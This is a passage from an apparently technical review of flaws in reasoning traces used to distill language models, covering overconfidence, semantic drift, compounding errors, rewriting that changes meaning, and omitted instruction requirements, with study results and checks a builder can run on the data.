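In their follow-up, Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, which is roughly how varied the problems are and how far the test departs from the training set. The chemistry data has 2,400 questions of six types, and the test questions come from the same collection. The programming data has 131 problems, used for both training and testing. The mathematics data has 14,000 problems, and the test problems come from separate competitions.

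Those datasets differ in subject as well as coverage, so the researchers also varied coverage within mathematics, training on between 1 and 512 problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems while shortening answers by up to a factor of eight. With 512, it fell behind reinforcement learning even on the training problems. On AIME24 and MATH-500, which were new to the model, SDPO hurt performance more when it had trained on fewer problems.

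The explanation therefore holds up fairly well. A student model that only labels three-month sales tables "trend" or "no trend" may not need to express doubt, but one that has to comment on any spreadsheet a manager uploads probably will.

One AIME24 problem shows how overconfident reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. It asks how many ways digits can fill a grid of two rows and three columns so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read the same way, add up to 99. The SDPO-trained model worked out that the digits in the top row must sum to 8 and the two digits in each column to 9. It then counted ten possible pairs for each column and multiplied to get 1,000, without applying the condition on the top row. It checked its work against the sample grid in the problem, but that grid satisfies both conditions, so the check couldn't reveal the mistake. The model trained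 with reinforcement learning kept returning to the constraints and found the right answer, 45.

### A teacher that knows more than the student

A student can also learn to be confident when only its teacher has grounds to be. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue this about on-policy distillation in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They didn't test SFT on fixed traces, but a teacher that has seen the answer has the same advantage over the student there.

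In their setup, the model ends each answer with a number such as "Confidence: 0.85". A teacher that can see the solution will give a number close to 1, and training pushes the student to match that number along with the rest of the teacher's output.

The main part of the argument is a short proof. Let X be the question and Z the extra information given only to the teacher. Let R be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The student's success rate is μ(X) = P(R = 1 | X), and the teacher's is μ_T(X, Z) = P(R = 1 | X, Z).

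1. If Z carries information about R that X lacks, the teacher's success rate varies with Z even for a single question. No rule based on X alone can reproduce it.
2. The closest such rule, measured by squared error, predicts the average of μ_T over the possible values of Z.
3. By the law of total expectation, that average is P(R = 1 | X), which is the student's own success rate μ(X).
4. An error remains, equal to the variance of the teacher's rate around that average: E[(μ_T − μ)²] = E[Var(μ_T | X)] > 0. This is the projection error.

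Suppose half of the possible hints for a question give a 95% chance of success and the other half give 25%. The best prediction without seeing the hint is 60%, which is off by 35 points either way. This leaves a squared error of 0.1225, which training can't remove. The student should state its own success rate because it can't know the teacher's.

Step 3 holds only if the hints are a fair sample and the student's success rate equals the average success rate across them. In practice, developers choose hints that help, and the student has to answer without any. Suppose every hint raises the chance of success to 95%, but the student succeeds only 40% of the time unaided. The teacher's confidence is then easy to predict from the question but far too high for the student. Zhang and colleagues call this "optimism bias" and treat it separately from the projection error. It probably describes real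 training better than the projection error does.

They also argue that extra information makes the teacher concentrate its probability on fewer possible next tokens, so a student that matches the teacher concentrates its own probability too much. Kim and colleagues' follow-up supports this for one model. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. SDPO reduced the average entropy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 0.378 to 0.248, but the average entropy of Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, stayed at 0.10.

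Zhang and colleagues tested two models on chemistry questions and tool use. Before distillation, Qwen3-8B answered 31.0% of the chemistry questions correctly and stated an average confidence of 89.7%. After SDFT, a method in which the teacher is given a reference answer, accuracy was 49.1% and confidence was 97.2%. After SDPO, accuracy was 80.6% and confidence was 93.5%.

Average confidence rose in all eight combinations of model, task and method, which the paper presents as worsening overconfidence. However, accuracy rose by more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in every case. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry, the gap fell from 58.7 points to 48.1 with SDFT and 12.9 with SDPO.

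The clearest harm was to how Qwen3-8B ranked its answers after SDFT on tool use. Its average confidence reached 99.6%, and the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 39.6% to 8.5%, presumably because most answers were tied near the top. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no teacher, left a slightly larger ECE than SDPO in three of four comparisons. The experiments therefore show that this kind of distillation leaves models badly overconfident, but they don't show that the informed teacher is the cause.

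To fix this, they separate the confidence from the rest of the answer. The student attempts each question several times without extra information, and a program calculates its success rate, which replaces the confidence number in both the student's answer and the teacher's prompt. Training on the reasoning continues as before. Eight attempts per question were enough in their tests.

With SDPO on tool use, this cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.298 to 0.133 and raised accuracy from 66.2% to 70.9%. With SDFT on chemistry, ECE fell from 0.486 to 0.266 and accuracy barely changed, but the model became underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 38.2% and an accuracy of 50.0%.

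### Copying the teacher's confidence

Overconfidence can pass to a student even when the teacher has no extra information. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems with five answer options. The student was an 86-million-parameter classifier that chose an option without writing reasoning. It learned from the gold answers and the probabilities the teacher gave to the five options.

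| Model | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5 | 44.7 |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 48 | 26.6 |
| Probe | 52 | 50.3 |
| Student trained on the probe's probabilities | 35.5 | 29.4 |

The probe is a small network that takes the teacher's internal states as input and predicts the right option. Brown and Russell trained it on the gold answers, and its confidence closely matched its accuracy. When the probe's probabilities replaced the teacher's, the student's gap fell from about 21 points to about 6.

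Random guessing would score 20%, so neither student was good at the task. A student trained on the gold answers alone reached 29.3%, so the probe did little for accuracy beyond undoing the harm from the teacher's probabilities. The student never reads or writes a trace, so the experiment can't show whether confidence also spreads through written reasoning.

Xi and colleagues studied that case in September 2026, with ordinary SFT on fixed traces. Qwen3-14B answered trivia questions and stated its confidence from 1 to 100 at the end of each trace. A probe read the model's internal state between the reasoning and the answer and estimated the chance the answer was right. A program then replaced the stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and the researchers fine-tuned the base version of the same model on 10,000 of these traces.

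In one example, the model reasons that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture and gives its confidence as 85%. The right answer is Glasgow. The program changed both mentions of 85 to 66 and left the rest of the trace alone, including the wrong answer.

On the three sets of questions unlike the training data, the student's ECE was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original model. A student trained on the same kind of traces with the original numbers had an ECE of 0.522, so it was almost as overconfident as its teacher. The two students were about equally accurate, so the numbers in the training text changed the student's stated confidence but hardly affected its answers.

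Students also copied the flaws in their labels. Xi and colleagues trained another student on labels based on how often the model repeated the same answer. For 13.4% of questions, this frequency was far below the probe's estimate and understated the model's accuracy by 38 points on average, and the student made the same error.

A label can also be accurate but hard to learn from. The share of right answers over repeated attempts, which is also the basis of Zhang and colleagues' remedy, estimated accuracy on the training questions better than the probe did. But students trained on that share had an ECE of 0.227 on the unfamiliar questions, twice that of the probe-trained student. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's estimate reflects something the model can recognize in a new question, while some of the variation in measured accuracy is specific to each question, so the student can only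 memorize it.

None of these labels identifies mistakes that the model makes consistently. When the model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, the probe's average confidence was still 0.67. The probe's scale also did not transfer to mathematics, so this method has proved useful only for factual questions with short answers.

### What a builder can check and change

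Counting doubt markers takes little effort, so a builder should do it before and after any step that rewrites traces, such as asking a model to make them more concise, and should compare counts per thousand tokens as well as totals. A sharp drop is a reason to train a small student on each version before going further. A smaller drop may be harmless. For example, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode wrote fewer markers after reinforcement learning, and its competition scores stayed about the same. Comparing counts also won't reveal a trace that was overconfident from the start, such as the one that "proves" demand is falling, because it had no doubt markers to remove.

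Comparing confidence with accuracy takes more care, because the answer filter distorts the comparison. The model that states 90% confidence is right only 70% of the time, but every trace left after filtering has a correct answer, so 90% looks too low. The student will still learn to say 90%. The builder therefore has to compare confidence with accuracy on all the sampled traces before filtering, and again on the student's answers to new questions after training.

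The sample also has to be large enough. With 100 answers and 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so a 20-point gap is clear but a 5-point gap could be noise. Separating the results by type of question and by position in the trace also helps, because Lin and colleagues found that averages over whole runs of AI agents hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good reasoning, since a medical model discussed later became better calibrated while its reasoning steps got worse.

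If the traces state a confidence, the builder can replace it with a probe's estimate, which requires access to the model's internal states, or with the success rate over repeated attempts, which requires only a way to check answers. The success rate is less dependable. In Xi and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-14B, using it cut ECE by more than half on the three unfamiliar sets of factual questions but left ECE slightly higher than in the original model on multiple-choice questions. A builder who uses it should take the attempts from the student, because a stronger teacher's success rate would be too high.

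The builder should also change any confidence stated earlier in the trace to match the new number, and drop traces whose wording contradicts it. Xi and colleagues tried a method that trains only the final number. In 28% of the responses that also stated a number earlier, the two differed by more than 20 points. With their own method, this happened in 0.1%.

Adding "perhaps" and "maybe" at random to overconfident traces would teach the student to hedge at a certain rate, whatever the difficulty of the step, because the hedges would fall on right and wrong steps alike. The uncertainty markers that a model generates itself are more informative. In Kim and colleagues' follow-up, entropy at those words was about 3.5 times the average, so they tend to appear where the model is uncertain how to continue.

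The text after an expression of doubt also matters. When Kim and colleagues inserted "Wait, is that correct?" into failed traces, the model wrote a new continuation and could act on the question. If a hedge is pasted into a finished trace, the text after it stays the same, so the student would learn to express doubt without acting on it.

Asking the teacher to express more doubt doesn't solve the problem either if it can still see the solution. In the follow-up, a prompt that asked for as much uncertainty as possible raised the number of uncertainty markers per trace from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below the 182.5 in ordinary traces. Students trained on the resulting traces did slightly better but still lost much of their accuracy. A builder who wants useful doubt in the training set is better off keeping traces in which the teacher had to find the answer itself, including the places where it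 stopped to check.

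## Semantic drift: steps that move away from the question

In the invented sales trace that switches from units sold to profit, the semantic drift happens while the teacher is writing. Drift can also enter later, when a person or a model paraphrases or shortens a finished trace. For example, an editing model might shorten the teacher's sound statement "sales fell in March, but three months are too few to call it a trend" to "sales fell in March, a three-month trend", which reverses the conclusion about the trend.

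Researchers also use "drift" for the statistical distance between the text a teacher model generates and the text its student would generate. A trace can be correct even if it is far from anything the student would generate. But the distance affects how well the student learns, and its effects are hard to separate from those of a change in meaning.

### Local and global errors

The damage from a wrong step depends on whether later steps build on it. Havrilla and Iyer tested this in a controlled experiment published in February 2024. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters, on 20,000 traces per task, all written by a program. The tasks included adding numbers of up to ten digits and finding the median of up to ten numbers.

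They corrupted the traces in two ways. Static noise changes digits after the program has finished the trace, so later steps still use the right numbers. Dynamic noise changes a number while the program is still running, so later steps inherit the mistake. In a trace that adds up the three months of sales, the two kinds of error might look like this:

- Local error (static noise): 40 + 42 = 83. Adding 39 gives 121.
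- Global error (dynamic noise): 40 + 42 = 83. Adding 39 gives 122.

With static noise, the model still learned addition perfectly when 70% of the digits in every trace were corrupt, and failed only at 90%. Median finding was largely unaffected at 25% but got worse at higher rates, mostly on lists of even length, where the model has to average the two middle numbers. With dynamic noise in every trace, the model could not reliably learn to find medians at rates above 30%, and it performed very poorly on all tasks above 50%.

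The two sets of rates are not directly comparable, because one dynamic error can spoil many later lines. Dynamic noise can also make a trace much longer. *Training LLMs with Noisy Algorithmic Chain of Thought*, an earlier workshop paper by Havrilla, describes static noise as changing a trace's content and dynamic noise as changing both its content and form.

Havrilla and Iyer explain the difference through attention, the mechanism that lets a model use any earlier text when it predicts the next token. In the local example, the student can predict 121 from the sales figures in the question, so it can learn to ignore the 83. In the global example, 122 follows only from the 83, so the student has to rely on the wrong number to fit the text, and the later steps contain no better number to use instead. This explanation is a hypothesis, since they did not examine what the models attended to.

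Digit frequencies may also explain part of the result. If corruption replaces a digit with one of the other nine at random, then at a 70% corruption rate the right digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong one about 8%. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common, so the traces no longer show which one is right.

Errors in a prompt's examples lower accuracy more than errors in training data do. GPT-4 solved 92% of ten-digit additions when given six correct examples, but its accuracy fell steadily to zero as the share of examples with corrupt digits rose to 100%. A builder who prompts the teacher with sample traces should check those samples first.

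### Drift in word problems

Later work in natural language supports part of this. Chandra and colleagues had a larger model write thoroughly flawed solutions to competition problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas. The accuracy of their student model, Gemma-2B, fell steadily as the share of flawed solutions in its training set rose from 25% to 100%. They did not compare local errors with global ones.

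*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that comparison with iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. The generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check whether a step uses the right ones. The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. The table gives accuracy in percent.

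| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Taken from a different problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace, only the answer | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Scrambling the opening of a trace resembles a local error, because the names and numbers are still present and the later sentences are intact. It did no harm at the 10% setting. A trace from a different problem has drifted completely, and models trained on such traces did slightly worse than models trained on no traces. On the longer problems, both groups of models did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would score about 15%.

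Training only on valid traces does not prevent drift. The model in the first row wrote invalid traces for 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20, and 31.6% on those with 23. At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces had correct form and arithmetic and failed only on meaning, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity.

For example, one problem has 21 manatees in each salt marsh and 21 salivary glands in each manatee. A correct trace counts a manatee's organs by adding its salivary glands to its ilea (parts of the intestine). A trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands gets the same total, so it would pass both an arithmetic check and an answer filter.

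Such coincidences are unusually likely in iGSM, where every number is a remainder after division by 23 and so has only 23 possible values. The 31.6% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to ordinary mathematics. The rise with difficulty is more informative, and is a reason to look for drift in problems harder than those in the training set.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each step has an independent 2% chance of an error. A trace of *n* steps then has a 0.98ⁿ chance of containing no errors, which is 82% for 10 steps, 55% for 30 and 13% for 100.

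Steps in a real reasoning trace are not independent, partly because one error makes others more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Asking models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. Removing older turns from the context helped, but the task didn't require them.

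*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes that task as looking up numbers in a dictionary and keeping a running sum. Self-conditioning occurred in Qwen3 models of every size from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but disappeared when the models used thinking mode.

How self-conditioning affects the 55% of traces without errors depends on what the 2% measures. If it is the error rate while a trace is still free of errors, self-conditioning leaves the 55% unchanged and adds errors to the other 45%. If it is the average over all the steps in a dataset, which is what a builder would usually measure, the errors are concentrated in fewer traces and more than 55% have none.

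Self-correction also improves the outcome. If a model repairs half of its errors before they matter, the effective error rate is 1% per step, and about 74% of 30-step traces have no uncorrected error.

Some models repair far more than half of such errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that when steps in its reasoning were altered, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model carried the error forward in only 5.1% of cases on GSM8K and 2.7% on MMLU. However, the altered steps came after the model's main reasoning, when it may already have worked out the answer. Errors inside that reasoning are probably harder to repair, and a step that drifts from the question may be harder still, because swapping one quantity for another often leaves no visible contradiction.

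### Training on what the student can follow

Errors can also build up in the student because, during fine-tuning, it learns to predict each token from text the teacher wrote. In use, the student continues its own text, and after a small mistake that text may be unlike anything in its training data.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, tried to reduce this problem with a method called DISCORD, published in May 2026. It leaves the teacher's text unchanged and gives each token a weight:

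rₜ = σ(log(p_S / p_T)) = p_S / (p_S + p_T)

Here p_S is the probability the student currently gives the token and p_T is the teacher's. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each token's usual contribution by this weight.

If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher assigns it 0.6, the weight is 0.33. If the student assigns it 0.01 and the teacher 0.9, the weight is 0.01. Ordinary SFT changes the student most at tokens to which it assigns low probability. DISCORD reduces the influence of many of those tokens, so the student learns mainly from steps that are already close to what it would generate.

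The weight does not measure whether a token is correct. If a wrong token had a probability of 0.05 under the teacher but 0.4 under the student, its weight is 0.89, higher than that of most correct tokens. The traces therefore still need to be checked for errors when DISCORD is used, and its developers applied it only to traces with correct final answers.

In the main experiment, the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote one trace for each of 7,500 problems from the MATH training set, under headings for understanding, planning, solving, verifying and answering. The student, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, scored 60.2% on MATH-500 with the teacher's prompt and no training. Ordinary SFT lowered its score to 58.0%, while DISCORD raised it to 62.6%.

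DISCORD also beat SFT on three sets of competition problems, by 0.7 to 7.5 points, though the largest gain is only three problems out of 40. On GSM8K, where traces are shorter, DISCORD scored 83.0% and SFT scored 83.5%. These results come from one random seed. GKD, which also trains the student on its own text, reached 62.8% on MATH-500 but took 49.6 GPU-hours instead of 3.1.

To test whether DISCORD helps the student continue its own text, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the student's predictions were from the teacher's. For both SFT and DISCORD, the accumulated gap over the first 32 tokens was about 32% larger on student-written text than on teacher-written text. Over 256 tokens, it was 67% larger for SFT and 39% larger for DISCORD.

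They then compared the traces on 200 problems that both students had answered correctly, 100 from MATH and 100 from OlympiadBench.

| Measure | OlympiadBench, SFT | OlympiadBench, DISCORD | MATH, SFT | MATH, DISCORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed-but-correct traces | 26% | 11% | 20% | 7% |
| Clean and reliable traces | 46% | 88% | 29% | 90% |
| Repeated four-word sequences | 56% | 33% | 65% | 27% |
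| Continues after the answer | 60% | 10% | 79% | 15% |
| Several final-answer statements | 59% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Average length (characters) | 5,328 | 1,651 | 4,383 | 1,358 |

The language model GPT-5.4-mini judged the first two measures, and the others are automatic counts. The drops in flawed-but-correct traces are unlikely to be due to chance, given their size and the number of samples. The judge was told not to mark a trace as flawed merely for being repetitive, so tidier endings alone shouldn't explain the drops.

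Even so, the SFT student kept writing after its answer in most of these traces, which suggests that it had not learned when to stop. A builder whose student stops normally may see a smaller benefit. The paper treats several final-answer statements in one trace as a sign of contradictory answers, but they can also repeat the same answer. In one sample trace, the SFT student gives the answer 743 repeatedly, each time under a new heading.

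That trace is also an example of imitation without understanding. The problem is to find the greatest prime factor of the number of divisors of 20²¹ × 23²¹. The SFT student correctly found 43 × 22 × 22 divisors and multiplied this out to 20,812. It had learned from the teacher to add a verification section, but under the heading "VERIFY" it checked nothing and factored 20,812 incorrectly, arriving at 743. The DISCORD student omitted the section, left the product in factored form and correctly answered 43.

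A builder can also reduce the distance by choosing different training text. Li and colleagues' *Beyond the Answer* proposes REDIST, a method that refines the student's own attempts into training traces. For all four student models tested, REDIST beat training on answers alone and training on the unrefined attempts on two tests that require combining facts from several passages.

How far traces are from the model's own writing can matter more than some errors. Before training, Gemma-2B had a loss of 0.55 to 0.59 on Chandra and colleagues' model-written traces and 0.86 on human-written ones, so the model-written traces were closer to its own writing. Training on a set in which a quarter of the traces were thoroughly flawed still gave better results than training on the human-written traces.

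### When rewriting changes the meaning

Builders often have another model shorten long traces, to cut training costs or to teach the student to write less. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite traces at four depths and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rewritten traces. The table shows accuracy when the target length was half the original. The figures for copied text and unchanged answers come from a separate sample of 100 rewrites at each depth.

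| Rewrite | Text copied word for word (median) | Same final answer | Mathematics accuracy | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.1% | 35.4% |
| Remove redundant words | 64% | 99% | 68.1% | 38.2% |
| Edit, merge and delete steps | 23% | 91% | 58.8% | 40.6% |
| Keep only the key information | 12% | 98% | 58.0% | 22.9% |
| Write a new solution to a template | 4% | 93% | 49.4% | 43.4% |

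In mathematics, removing words did no harm, but every deeper rewrite was harmful. Keeping only the key information preserved the final answer in 98% of cases, yet accuracy fell by nine points. Checking that the rewrite reaches the same answer would not have revealed this drop.

The loss in accuracy isn't just due to shorter text. When the target was 90% of the original length, three kinds of rewrite each kept about 93%, but accuracy was 66.9% after removing words, 59.0% after editing steps and 61.8% after keeping only the key information.

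The results are less consistent elsewhere. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, editing steps did not lower the score, but keeping only the key information lowered it by 3.6 points. On a second training set with much longer traces, deeper rewriting did not consistently make results worse. Lyu and colleagues conclude that deep rewriting can help on general questions. The template rewrite did help on them, but the 22.9% in the table is a large exception.

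They attribute the loss in mathematics to broken links between steps. That may be right, but a deeper rewrite also replaces more of the teacher's wording with Gemini's, which could move the text further from what the student would write. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) uses the second effect deliberately, to make traces worse for training other models. Its method removes the teacher's self-talk but loses very little information, so a faithful rewrite can still be poor training data.

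Deleting individual words can change the meaning directly. One method that Lyu and colleagues tested removes the words a model finds most surprising, which often include numbers and operators. With half the text as the target, mathematics accuracy fell to 33.3%. When they protected numbers, symbols and logical words, it was 60.8%. (Another of their tables gives 45.0% for the unprotected version, which would make the benefit smaller.)

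In one trace, about the energy needed to accelerate a one-kilogram mass from 2 to 6 metres per second, this method deleted the word "not" from a statement that the observer's frame of reference does not affect the calculation. The altered statement contradicted the next sentence, but the final answer was still 16 joules.

The original trace also wrongly claimed that the energy is the same for every observer. To someone moving alongside at 2 metres per second, the mass goes from 0 to 4 metres per second and gains only 8 joules. Three of Gemini's four rewrites repeated the claim. Comparing a rewrite with its source can reveal new errors but not ones carried over from the source.

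Leaving gaps in a trace may be worse than removing the trace altogether. When Havrilla and Iyer deleted each line of every addition trace with 75% probability, accuracy fell to about 60%, compared with 91% when they deleted all the intermediate lines. The random gaps gave the model no consistent procedure to learn.

Shortening can also have effects that accuracy tests miss. Zeng, Chen and colleagues found in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) that methods for compressing models' reasoning often made the models less safe, more prone to invent facts or less reliable across languages.

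### Checking for drift

A simple check is to give another model the trace without the prompt and ask what question the trace answers. For the sales trace, a reply such as "Did profit show a trend?" would reveal the drift. The builder should first remove any opening lines that restate the question, since the other model could just copy them. This check can miss a trace that drifts midway and then returns to the question. The studies above don't measure how well it works, so it is worth trying first on a few traces with known drift.

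Tracking quantities is more thorough. The reviewer lists each quantity with its meaning, value, unit and source, then checks that every later step uses the right quantity. In the sales trace, neither "profit" nor "steady costs" would have a source in the prompt. Comparing values alone is not enough, as the manatee example shows.

*Watch Your Steps* (2024) reports that only 2.6% of all traces, but 22% of incorrect ones, had errors in how their steps fit together. Even careful annotators had trouble spotting these errors. More than 80% of them came from three kinds of task, so a builder could check a small sample of each task and then concentrate on those where the errors are most common.

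Automatic tracking can introduce errors. The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) marks a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier wrong step. When it misjudged one early statement, it could then flag dozens of sound steps, and these inherited flags made up 44% of its false alarms. A reviewer should therefore check the first flagged step in a run before rejecting the rest.

After any rewrite, the builder should check the two versions for differences in numbers, units, negations, conditions and expressions of doubt. A program can list most of these differences, and a reviewer can then judge whether they change the meaning.

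A general similarity score is a weaker test. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reworded programming tasks and measured how much the models' explanations changed, on a scale where 0 means identical wording. More than half of the explanations that changed by 0.30 or more, a difference a reader would notice, still came with code that passed the original tests. Deleting a "not" would probably change the score very little.

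## Incomplete instruction following: requirements the trace leaves out

A trace can leave out part of what the prompt asked for without containing a wrong step, so a reviewer who looks only for wrong steps can miss the omission.

Suppose a builder tells the teacher to write its trace in numbered steps. The user's prompt gives the three months of sales and asks whether they show a trend. It also asks for a reason, one limitation and the name of the best month. The teacher writes this trace: "Sales rose by 2, then fell by 3, so they have no steady direction. I should add that three months is a short period." Its answer is "No clear trend, because sales rose and then fell."

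This example has three errors. The steps in the teacher's trace aren't numbered, although the builder's instruction required it. The trace also leaves out the best month, which was part of the user's task. Finally, the trace includes a limitation that is missing from the answer.

An answer filter misses all three failures because "no clear trend" matches the gold answer. Some checkers are also lenient by design. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, the chemistry and mathematics prompts told the model to box its final answer, but the checker also accepted correct answers in other formats. This is sensible for measuring a model's knowledge, but a builder who filters traces this way will keep those with correct but unboxed answers.

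### How often models leave requirements out

Models follow instructions about the trace much less often than instructions about the answer. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with one instruction that a program could check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. On average, the models followed the instruction 15.6% of the time when it applied to the trace and 57.3% of the time when it applied to the explanation in the main response. No model ever wrote its trace entirely in capital letters or in JSON when told to.

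Some of that 15.6% is luck, because 14 of the 52 instructions to reason in a particular language asked for English, and a model that always reasons in English would pass those 14 (27%). In another example, DeepSeek-R1 had to work out 10 + 5 with fewer than five words of reasoning. Its trace began by restating the limit, which already broke it, but its answer of 15 was correct, so a filter that checks only the answer would keep the trace.

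*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF to test whether reasoning models follow requirements in the user's task. It has 420 mathematics prompts with one to three checkable requirements each. The best of the 23 models tested, Qwen3-14B, met every requirement in 50.7% of the prompts and met 67.1% of the requirements in an average prompt.

It is unclear whether filtering traces by answer makes omitted requirements more common. Right answers that also met every requirement were rare, and Fu and colleagues suggest that models often sacrifice one goal for the other. If so, the filter would favor traces that ignore instructions. But the combination would be rare even without such a tradeoff. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered 31.7% of the prompts correctly and met all the requirements in 17.1%, so if the two were independent, it would do both in only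 5.4%.

Reasoning can cause a model to miss requirements. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested 15 models on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with simple requirements, and ComplexBench, whose requirements often depend on one another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the share of requirements met for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for every model on ComplexBench. On IFEval, the share fell by 16 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 75.2% to 59.0%, but by only 0.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

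Li and colleagues also read more than 1,500 examples by hand. Reasoning helped with structured formats and unusual wording rules, such as using the letter q six times. It did harm when a model focused on the content and missed a simple rule such as a word limit, or when it added seemingly helpful text, such as English in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by running five Qwen3 models on IFEval with their built-in thinking mode on and off. Thinking lowered the share of prompts with every requirement met by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10 to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Compliance rose by 5.3 points for rules about counting and structure and fell by 8.5 points for rules about exact form, such as "no commas". Between answers of similar length, the drop for exact form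 was only about two points, so much of the harm came from longer answers having more places to break a rule.

Mentioning a requirement in the trace doesn't ensure that the answer meets it. Senthil Kumar used a search model to score how closely each trace matched the requirement. For counting and structure rules, the score had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the answer complied. Senthil Kumar calls this an "execution gap", though the score measures the text's relevance, not the quality of the plan. In an example from *Instructions are all you need* (2025), a model's trace planned a poem with a title, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas, but the poem didn't follow the plan. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) uses the term "reasoning abandonment" for cases where the answer doesn't address something raised in the reasoning.

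One likely cause is the distance between the instruction and the answer. Fu and colleagues found that models met fewer requirements when their traces were longer. Repeating the requirements at the end of the trace raised the share of prompts in which Qwen3-32B met all of them from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its share of right answers from 70.0% to 63.8%. A builder could try repeating the requirements while generating traces, since the answer filter would remove the extra wrong answers, but would have to sample more traces.

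These figures come mostly from small or medium-sized open models, and Kwon and colleagues excluded closed models because their traces were unavailable. The strongest current teachers may do better, so a builder should test the teacher they plan to use.

### Inherited omissions and forgotten skills

A student model can miss a prompt's requirements because it learned from traces that omitted things their prompts asked for. It can also miss them because it forgot a skill it had before fine-tuning, which the training data never required. Correcting the traces helps only with the first problem, so the second needs a different remedy.

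Fu and colleagues tested the effects of ordinary distillation. They used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to write traces for about 40,000 mathematics problems. They kept 18,000 that had correct answers and were at most 8,192 tokens long, then fine-tuned four student models on them. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Student | All MathIF requirements met | Average mathematics accuracy |
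|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 → 7.9 | 1.2 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 → 7.9 | 13.6 → 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 → 7.9 | 18.9 → 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 → 8.1 | 20.7 → 29.1 |

Three of these drops are nine prompts or fewer out of 420, which could be chance. The drop for Qwen2.5-7B, from 67 prompts to 33, is much clearer. All four students ended at 33 or 34 prompts, perhaps because an ordinary solution happens to satisfy about that many.

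Forgetting explains the students' omissions better than copying from their teacher does. The teacher, QwQ-32B, met all the requirements in 40.2% of the same prompts. Fu and colleagues also added these requirements only to the test prompts, so the training traces had no such requirements to omit.

Newer results show a larger loss in students that followed instructions well before fine-tuning. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared eight published models fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning traces with the models they were made from. After fine-tuning, the share of IFEval prompts on which the models met every requirement fell on average from 71.3% to 52.7%. On MathIF it fell from 50.1% to 21.3%, while the share of right answers rose from 40.6% to 65.0%. One fine-tuned model solved a polynomial problem correctly but wrote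 a capital R in an answer that had to be in lowercase.

Tang and colleagues did not train these eight models themselves, so inherited omissions could have contributed. Their nutrition experiment is easier to interpret. They fine-tuned three models to estimate nutrients from meal descriptions in English, then tested them on descriptions in other languages, with an instruction to answer in the same language. The original models did so 77.3% of the time and the fine-tuned models 1.9%. The fine-tuned models could not have copied this error from their training data, because the English answers there matched the language of the descriptions.

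Part of the forgetting may come from answers getting shorter, which leaves less room for required sections or keywords. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that after one ordinary fine-tuning run, Qwen3-4B's IFEval answers shrank from an average of 1,721 characters to 572.

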